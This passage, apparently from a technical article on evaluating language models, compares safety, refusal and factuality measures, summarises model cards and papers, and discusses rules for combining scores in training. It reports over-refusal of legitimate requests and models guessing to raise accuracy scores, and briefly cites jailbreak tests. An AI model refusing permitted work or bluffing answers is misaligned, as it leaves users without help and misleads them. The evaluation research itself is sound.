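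The earlier cards do give a sense of how the two rates move together. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro's text violations were 10.4 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while its unjustified refusals were 3.7 points higher. Violations in the image test also rose, by 3.1 points. The changes in text violations and refusals look like the usual trade-off. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), published a month later, reports that both rates fell relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, text violations by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals by 10.4. Developers can evidently improve both at once, at least from some starting points.

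Since then, unjustified refusals have risen in each of the four main Flash releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a rise of 0.8 points, and the company's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports one of 0.25, although Google DeepMind had trained 3.6 Flash to minimise refusals of beneficial uses. It reported further rises of 0.84 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a fixed test, these would add up to about 3 points, but the test kept changing, so the real total could be larger or smaller. Each card describes unjustified refusals as low, which may well be true, but comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a slow drift. Running the current test on both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash would show the total change.

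The written summaries do not consistently reflect the scores. In July 2026, multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points, and Google DeepMind wrote that the new model outperformed the old one. In September they rose by 5.4 points, and the company wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a model that "outperforms" its predecessor on safety and tone, although all five scores changed by less than 0.4 points and two of the three safety scores were marginally worse.

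### What xAI and Anthropic report

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives actual rates instead of differences. The company tested the model on several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and a separate model judged whether Grok helped or refused. The violation rate was 0.00. Adding a jailbreak to the user's message raised it only to 0.01, or 0.02 when several copies of the model worked together.

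A rate of 0.00 is rounded, so on 3,000 prompts it could still include up to 14 violations. More importantly, a model that refused every request would have matched Grok's score, and xAI does not report a rate of unjustified refusals alongside it. The company says it trains Grok not to over-refuse sensitive or controversial questions and uses both harmless and harmful requests in reinforcement learning. That method is sensible, but without the rate of unjustified refusals, readers cannot check whether it worked.

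Other tests of the same model gave much higher violation rates. On AgentHarm, a public test in which the model is asked to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment, the rate was 0.30. In xAI's automated audit, where another model invents detailed scenarios to pressure Grok, it was 0.14 in chat. A violation rate depends on the prompts used, and a direct request for help with a serious crime is about the easiest kind to recognise. Developers can still use a test with a score of 0.00 to detect whether a later checkpoint gets worse. But the test gives them almost no failures to learn from, so they need the harder tests for hill-climbing.

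Anthropic discusses both kinds of error in its Claude models. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Testing only malicious requests would have shown just the improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

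A model can have a low average rate of over-refusal and still have problems in particular areas. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed these by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions its app gives the model), and planned to address them in training for later models. Testing the model without that prompt could therefore still reveal the problem after app users had stopped encountering it.

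Many products surround the model with separate classifiers that block certain requests or answers, so a team could halve the model's own refusals without making much difference to users whose requests the classifiers stop. Google ran its first Gemini safety tests without such filters, which is the right choice for finding out what the training did, but users face refusals from the whole product. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless or borderline uses out of caution, though they make fewer such errors than those around Fable 5 did at launch.

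### From judging the request to judging the answer

The tests described so far mostly start by sorting requests into those the model should refuse and those it should answer. This works poorly for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. Someone who asks how much current it takes to set off a firework may be preparing a display or building a bomb. A general explanation would be fine for either person, while a full circuit diagram might not be. If the test allows only "answer" or "refuse", the correct label depends on a motive that the model can't see.

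In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead. During training, an answer that breaks the safety policy loses reward, and more serious violations lose more. A safe answer earns reward for being helpful, whether the model does what the user asked or explains why it can't and offers a safe alternative. The model can therefore explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous detail. The researchers found that this made models safer and more helpful than training them to refuse, especially on dual-use questions, and that the remaining violations were less severe. xAI used similar techniques in some areas when training Grok 4.20, although its main refusal test still measures only whether the model helped or refused.

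Judging answers also gives credit for responses that neither fully comply nor refuse. Anthropic observed that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for instance by asking what a requested program is for before starting work. A grader that must choose between "helped" and "refused" has no good label for such a response.

Grading becomes harder, though. Spotting a refusal is usually easy, but deciding whether a partial explanation of a chemical process leaves out enough to be safe may take a chemist. Unjustified refusals also become harder to count. A model that responds to a legitimate question with three paragraphs of general safety advice hasn't refused or broken a rule, but the user still has to look elsewhere for an answer.

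## Measuring factuality and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A wrong answer can do as much damage as an unsafe one, and it usually looks just like a right one. Developers use "factuality" for three abilities. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the model should recall the right year. If the user pastes in an inspection report and asks for a summary, the summary should not mention a crack that isn't in the report. And if the user asks what the designer ate for breakfast on opening day, the model should reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

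A model can have one of these abilities without the other. A summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in its source, or add something true that the source never mentioned. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore separates errors about the world from errors about supplied text. It adds that a wrong answer needn't be a random guess. Models also repeat popular misconceptions. A model that has read the same myth many times may be confident in it, and then teaching it to abstain when unsure won't help.

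### The three Gemini tests

The December 2023 text of *Gemini* compares Gemini Pro with and without factuality work and includes a separate test for each ability. Neither version could search the web.

| Test | Measure | Without factuality work | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-seeking prompts, mostly without a source | Inaccurate answers, according to human fact-checkers | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Prompts that require the model to stick to a supplied source | Attribution to the source, according to human checkers | 40.2% | 59.7% |
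| Unanswerable prompts | Correct hedging, according to an automatic check | 0% | 69.3% |

The improvements are far larger than the margins of error, which were at most about two points where the team reported them. But the final model still failed about 40% of the attribution test, which the 3.4% figure alone doesn't show.

The 0% in the last row suggests that the hedging test contained only unanswerable prompts, since a model that never hedges would have got some answerable ones right. If so, a model that said "I don't know" to everything would have scored 100%. As with refusals, developers also need to measure the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. In a small test of 50 items in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked evidence brought their hallucination rate to 0%, but both models also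 declined 10% of the answerable items.

Attribution tests have a similar gap because they don't detect omissions. A discharge summary that contains only the patient's correct name has no unsupported claims. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of methods for judging medical summaries, therefore lists omissions as a separate criterion from hallucinations.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

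One verdict per answer works for a date, but not for a long biography. If a single error makes the whole answer inaccurate, a biography with 38 true statements and two false ones counts the same as pure fiction. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring each claim instead:

1. The model answers a prompt such as a request for a short biography. The test sets aside any prompt that the model declines.
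2. A person or another model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. "She was a chemist from Leeds" becomes two.
3. A checker looks up each fact in a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in the original study, and marks it as supported or not.
4. The answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports. The model's score is the average over all its answers.

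For an answer *y* with a set of atomic facts *A*, and a source *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and scored the answers for factual accuracy. ChatGPT, in its early 2023 form, scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Both systems are long obsolete, but the pattern of errors is still interesting. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All the systems were also less accurate towards the end of an answer, so tests with one-line answers can miss much of the problem.

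Human checking cost about $4 per biography, too much for a test that a team wants to run every few days. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version that looks up passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its estimates of a model's score were within two percentage points of the human ones. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version with the same two main steps, splitting the text into facts and checking each one.

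The method gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. It also treats unsupported claims as false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, the relevant pages didn't mention something the researchers would have expected to find there. Five were matters of opinion, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

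The score's biggest weakness for hill-climbing is that it doesn't penalise omissions. Suppose a biography has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and scores 75%. The next checkpoint drops the ten shakiest claims, three of which were supported, so it has 27 supported claims out of 30 and scores 90%. Many readers would prefer this second version. But a third checkpoint that gives only the person's name and profession scores 100%, though few readers would consider it the best of the three.

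### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Questions with one short answer avoid most of these difficulties. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions from OpenAI, including who won a particular engineering award in 2010. For each question, two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, and at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models had to be wrong. Because the questions were selected partly for model errors, the error rate on SimpleQA doesn't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

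An automated grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong claim makes an answer incorrect even if it is hedged, as when the model names the right footballer but adds that another player may have scored too. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. They also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources give different dates, so differences between models that score close to 100% would mean little.

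Several numbers can summarise the three grades. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. "Correct given attempted" leaves out the questions it declined. The F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, works out as

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{all questions} + \text{attempted questions}}$$

The F-score deters guessing only weakly. An extra attempt adds 2 to the numerator if it is right and 1 to the denominator either way, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For a model with an F-score of 30%, even a guess with a 16% chance of being right raises the expected score. In the original results, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, even though GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude only 36.1%.

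Later tests have kept the three grades but sometimes changed their definitions. In SimpleQA, an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (October 2026), which still uses SimpleQA, instructs its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. An answer that gives the right month but leaves out the day would therefore count as not attempted under the original definitions and incorrect under those in *Cortex*.

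Google DeepMind's FACTS suite covers more kinds of factuality, with separate parts for answers from memory, from web search, from images and from a supplied document. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, tests knowledge and reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model fails to get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 57% for accuracy in April 2026, a record at the time, with a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

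### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers should expect results like this when they optimise for accuracy. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Kalai and colleagues' argument starts with pre-training. Correct spellings appear in the training data millions of times, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. A birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, and the number of birthdays that appear exactly once is a good guide to how many never appear. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a pre-trained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get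 at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

Post-training could then teach the model to say "I don't know". But if the score is accuracy, abstaining and answering wrongly both earn nothing, while a lucky guess earns a point. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its marking scheme may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

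The traditional remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the model should always answer. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 version gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

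In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | F-score | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% | 65% | 40 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores 40 points to A's 20 if each error subtracts a point, and B stays ahead with any penalty above 0.2. If the two models have the same knowledge and differ only in how readily they guess, A's 30 extra answers added 5 right ones and 25 wrong ones. Guesses that are right one time in six are worth making only if errors matter very little.

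Two OpenAI models provide a more extreme example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. A team optimising for accuracy would have kept o4-mini. But when both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini knew at least as much as o4-mini, and its lower accuracy on the standard test was due to caution.

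### Telling the model what an error costs

The GPT-5-mini result also illustrates the main new proposal from Kalai and colleagues, which is to state the scoring rule in the question. They call this an open rubric. Exam candidates usually know how examiners will mark wrong answers, but test designers have tended to apply penalties afterwards without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to use open rubrics in the main tests of coding, mathematics and other subjects, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when every headline score rewards guessing.

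In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were then at or near the frontier. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The table shows each model without and then with this check, on the ordinary questions that don't mention scoring. (The "wrong" and "abstained" figures follow from the two published scores and may be off by a point or so.)

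| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. The choice of score also affects the ranking. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy but narrowly second when a point is deducted for each error.

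Stating a one-point penalty in the question helped even without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. With the rule stated, the check improved the results at every penalty, including zero, where the score is just accuracy. The gain at zero is less impressive than it sounds because Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

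With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Evidently the models responded too little to the stated penalty because they overestimated their chances of being right. Wei and colleagues found the same overconfidence in 2024 when they asked older models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

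Some tests score those percentages directly by reporting calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. But a model that answers every question wrongly and says each time that it is 0% confident gets a perfect calibration score. Users would still have to read the wrong answers, and some would ignore the warning.

### Objections

The problem will remain even as models get better and use web search. Search helps with questions about award winners, but some birthdays are not written down anywhere, and scoring by accuracy will always reward guessing at those.

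Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, though others have concluded the opposite from proofs like the one about birthdays. They say their proof concerns models that have only been pre-trained, whose probabilities match the data. A program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be a very poor chatbot, so the practical question is how many useful answers a model has to give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

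A harder objection is that any penalty is arbitrary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is a nuisance, while inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone, and one value of *c* can't suit both. Stating the penalty makes the test fair, since the model is given the scoring rule. But real users hardly ever attach a penalty to their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A good open-rubric score shows that a model can follow a stated rule, but not that it would recognise unprompted that the question about the lift needs more care.

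It is also unclear how much of today's hallucination is due to accuracy scores. The experiment with four models shows that accuracy scores would discourage a team from adopting one fix, but not that teams have made their models guess to score higher. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of SimpleQA, while the popular leaderboards were still rewarding guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another source of pressure, the human raters behind reward models, who often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones. If raters' preferences matter more than accuracy scores, changing how benchmarks count errors will help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

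In development evaluations, a team that already records correct, wrong and abstained answers can compute the score for several wrong-answer penalties without rerunning the evaluation. If the same checkpoint scores highest at every plausible penalty, the team can select it without settling on an exact penalty.

### Training on factuality scores

Developers can also use factuality scores as a reward during training. The Gemini Team's reward model had separate outputs for factuality, helpfulness and safety. Reinforcement learning with human feedback, together with specially chosen fine-tuning examples, produced the gains in the first table above. The published comparison doesn't include the number of claims per answer, so the final model may have made fewer errors partly by making fewer claims.

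In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) applied the reward during pre-training. Their small model, with 1.4 billion parameters, read part of a document and wrote the next 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words). A stronger model checked this text for factual errors against the human author's original, which it treated as accurate, and ignored style. Training then favoured the continuations that scored best. Factuality improved by 36.2% relative to ordinary pre-training. Because the length was fixed, the model had little opportunity to raise its score by writing less, unlike a chatbot that chooses when to stop.

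How strongly a reward encourages short answers depends on how it counts claims. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that are supported, as in FActScore. An extra claim raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer. Adding a claim that is 85% certain to a biography that is 90% accurate therefore lowers the expected reward, and the safest course is to state only the surest fact. Min and colleagues' results suggest that the cuts would come at the ends of answers and in answers about obscure people. Because their score excludes prompts the model declines, refusing to write about obscure people would also raise it.

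Applying the penalty rule used for short answers avoids this problem. If each supported claim earns a point and each unsupported one loses *c* points, including a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), however accurate the rest of the answer is. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so the biography keeps the 85% claim. But the model can then gain points by padding the answer with trivial truths, so the grader also has to judge relevance.

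Ordinary preference training can also push models towards detail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that a model learns to supply detailed fabrications if the reward model favours long, confident answers. A team that adds a factuality reward to correct this needs to check whether it has removed the fabrications or just the detail. Suppose the average biography had 30 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones before the change. If it now has 30 and 5, the model has become more accurate. If it has 15 and 5, the number of unsupported claims has also halved, but only because the biographies are half as long.

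## Combining the three measures

Suppose a team has three checkpoints and can build on only one. X is the most helpful, Y is the safest and Z hallucinates least. Each score below runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Safety | Factuality | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.767 | 0.748 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
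| Z | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.763 | 0.761 |

X has the highest ordinary average, Z has the highest geometric mean, and only Y meets a rule that safety must reach 0.9. A team that chooses its rule after seeing the scores can justify any of the three, so it should choose the rule beforehand.

### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. For helpfulness *h*, safety *s* and factuality *f*, with weights that add up to 1, it is

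$$S = w_h h + w_s s + w_f f$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average. If safety counts double, Y moves from last place to first, scoring 0.80, compared with 0.76 for Z and 0.71 for X.

The weights determine how much of one measure can be traded for another. With equal weights, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a one-point rise in safety failures, a trade few people would defend if it were stated explicitly. Each measure's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If safety stays between 0.97 and 0.99 while helpfulness ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, differences in the equally weighted score come almost entirely from helpfulness.

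A sum also lets large gains hide a complete lack of progress elsewhere. Suppose a gain of 1 means closing the whole gap between the current checkpoint and the team's target. One change brings gains of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) on the three measures, and another brings (0.9, 0.9, 0.0). The arithmetic mean is 0.6 for both. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three gains multiplied together, separates them:

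$$\sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.6 \qquad \sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.0} = 0$$

The geometric mean's heavy penalty for a low score makes sense when failure on one measure makes good scores on the others useless. Doctors who rejected a medical assistant because it invented drug interactions would have no use for a politer version that invents just as many. The penalty also discourages a team from making easy gains on some measures while neglecting a harder one.

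The geometric mean is a bad choice when a gain of zero could be noise. Raising the last gain from 0 to 0.02 lifts the mean from 0 to about 0.25, and if the gap to the target was 50 questions, 0.02 is one extra right answer. The mean can also hide losses. Gains of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.6 have a positive product, so their geometric mean is 0.53 even though two of the measures got worse. A team can avoid this by averaging the scores instead of the gains, because scores are never negative.

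With gates, the team maximises one score and sets minimum values for the others, for example

$$\text{maximise } h \quad \text{subject to} \quad s \ge 0.9 \ \text{ and } \ f \ge 0.6$$

Gates suit commitments that nobody should trade away, such as the child safety targets that Google DeepMind's review council set for Gemini. But with a safety gate at 0.9, a checkpoint that scores 0.899 fails and one that scores 0.901 passes, even if the difference is due to chance, and each extra gate makes it more likely that a good checkpoint will fail by chance. Gates also give no credit for safety above the threshold, so hill-climbing on helpfulness can reduce safety to the minimum. Teams can also combine rules, and one experiment with automated AI researchers used a geometric mean with gates.

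The Pareto frontier requires no weights or minimum values. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. X, Y and Z are all on it. A fourth checkpoint with scores of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80 would not be, because Z scores higher on all three measures. The frontier removes checkpoints that nobody should want, but it doesn't choose among the rest. With twenty measures, almost every checkpoint is best at something, so the frontier removes very few.

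The best checkpoint under a weighted sum is always on the frontier if every weight is positive. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains, anything that beat it on one measure without losing on another would have had a higher sum. But a checkpoint can be on the frontier without being the best under any weighted sum. Take three checkpoints with helpfulness and safety scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.55, 0.55). All three are on the frontier, but no weighted sum ranks the balanced one first, because the better of the other two always scores at least 0.6. The geometric mean is highest for the balanced checkpoint, at 0.55 compared with 0.52 for the other two.

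### The same choice inside training

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so developers who want both helpfulness and safety have to combine the two scores there too. Training then applies the rule for combining them to a huge number of answers that nobody reads.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is an early, well-documented case. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model might struggle to learn both when to prefer the fuller answer and when the fuller answer is dangerous. It combined their scores, *R*ₕ and *R*ₛ, with a gate:

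$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that scored higher received its full reward for helpfulness. Splitting the reward model still seems to have been sensible, because *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that among the ten best models, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

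Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the human ratings as well. Raters ranked the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% and 67% of the time, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model *R*. The harmlessness rankings, together with labels of safe or unsafe, trained a cost model *C*, whose output is positive for harmful answers. Training then aims to

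$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the model's answers and *d* sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, the algorithm maximises 𝔼[*R*] − λ(𝔼[*C*] + *d*), in which λ works as a price on harm. If the average cost is above the limit, the algorithm raises the price. Once the model is safe enough, it lowers the price and helpfulness counts for more.

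Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high prices improved one aim at the expense of the other. Prices of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than the adjustable one, with GPT-4 as the judge. After three rounds of training, harmful answers had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the model much more helpful. (Each round brought fresh ratings, and the later ones brought new adversarial prompts, so the adjustable price deserves only part of the credit.)

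The limit applies to the average cost, which means many very safe answers can make up for a few terrible ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and offers an alternative that requires the model to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

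OpenAI chose a simpler rule for GPT-5. In the safe-completion training that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

The product ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their scores. Averaging *h* and *s* would give 0.5 both to perfect bomb-making instructions (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) and to a curt refusal (*h* = 0, *s* = 1). The product gives both 0, so the model has to produce an answer that is both safe and somewhat helpful to score above 0.

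Weighted sums remain common. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, lists the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, whose developers used explicit weights to combine checkable answers, a reward model and a reward for length. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that such weights don't always do what developers intend. If one aim is much easier than another, the model tends to pursue the easier one even when that aim has the smaller weight.

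Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also identified a subtler fault in how GRPO, a popular training algorithm, handles summed rewards. GRPO has the model write several answers to a prompt, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. Suppose there are two answers and two aims, each worth one point. If one answer meets neither aim and the other meets one, the better answer gets a training signal of +0.71. It gets the same signal if it meets both aims, because dividing by the spread cancels the difference. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. In tests on maths, coding and tool use, none of which involved safety, rescaling separately improved training, and giving the easy reward only when an answer also earned the hard one helped the model to pursue the more important aim.

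Gates have their own drawback, according to Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. Suppose correctness matters most and brevity, with a weight of 0.5, comes second. If a wrong but very short answer gets a signal of −0.5 for correctness and +1.5 for brevity, the total is +0.25, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. A gate that withholds the brevity reward from wrong answers prevents this, but the model then learns nothing about brevity from them. Yuan, Diao and colleagues instead shrink the secondary signal when it conflicts with the primary one, so that it can nearly cancel the primary signal but never reverse it. In the example, the total becomes about −0.05. Their method did best on the primary aim across several tasks and models.

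Developers also set the balance through the mixture of training data. Meta trained six versions of *Llama 2* on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed flat, but unjustified refusals became more common. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 1 in 2,000 ordinary prompts, too few to affect the average helpfulness score. It refused a far larger share of the 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to test for unjustified refusals.

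### How far the aims conflict

The clearest evidence that safety training can reduce accuracy comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With safety data that contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

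Much of this tax may come from the training examples. Safety data usually contains reasoning written by another model or a person, and imitating an unfamiliar style could disturb how the model reasons about everything else. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. Their 7-billion-parameter model started at 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

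| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance with DirectRefusal, the data set from *Safety Tax*, but only a fifth with STAR-1. Every version still ended at least nine points below the original model. A good part of the loss was therefore avoidable, but the experiment does not show whether the rest was.

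Factuality and safety can conflict too. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested methods that make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The methods made Llama 3 8B more accurate but also easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. Mahmoud and colleagues traced this to overlap between the components involved in hallucination and those involved in refusal, so suppressing hallucination also weakened refusal. Most developers improve factuality through training, which may have different side effects. Tan and colleagues, for example, rewarded factuality, safety and general quality during pre-training and reported gains on all three, including an 18.5% relative improvement in safety. However, their safety experiments used separate training data, so probably no single model achieved all the gains.

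Factuality and helpfulness conflict mostly over how much detail an answer should give. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) plots this trade-off as a curve of accuracy against the number of facts per answer. Its training examples left out only as many uncertain details as each accuracy target required. After training on them, the model still had to trade detail for accuracy, but it gave more facts at the same accuracy. When asked for complete accuracy, it produced answers containing only verified facts 23.6% of the time, while the untrained model never did.

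These studies all concern models that write text. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, a study from March that Plaut revised in August, looked at agents, models that act through tools such as email or patient records. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much larger. The safe course is to find out or ask, but the untrained agents usually just acted. The experiment went as follows:

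1. Plaut divided the tasks at random into 72 for training and 72 for testing, and repeated the experiment with three different divisions.
2. Two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored existing agents' attempts at the tasks from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness.
3. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned from pairs of attempts, one with a much higher score than the other. Some trained on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, some on one after the other and some on the average of both.
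4. Plaut swapped the graders for the final test. If a model had learned from GPT-5 mini's scores, Qwen graded it, and vice versa, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo the safety training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. To measure this, Plaut calculated how much of the safety gain persisted:

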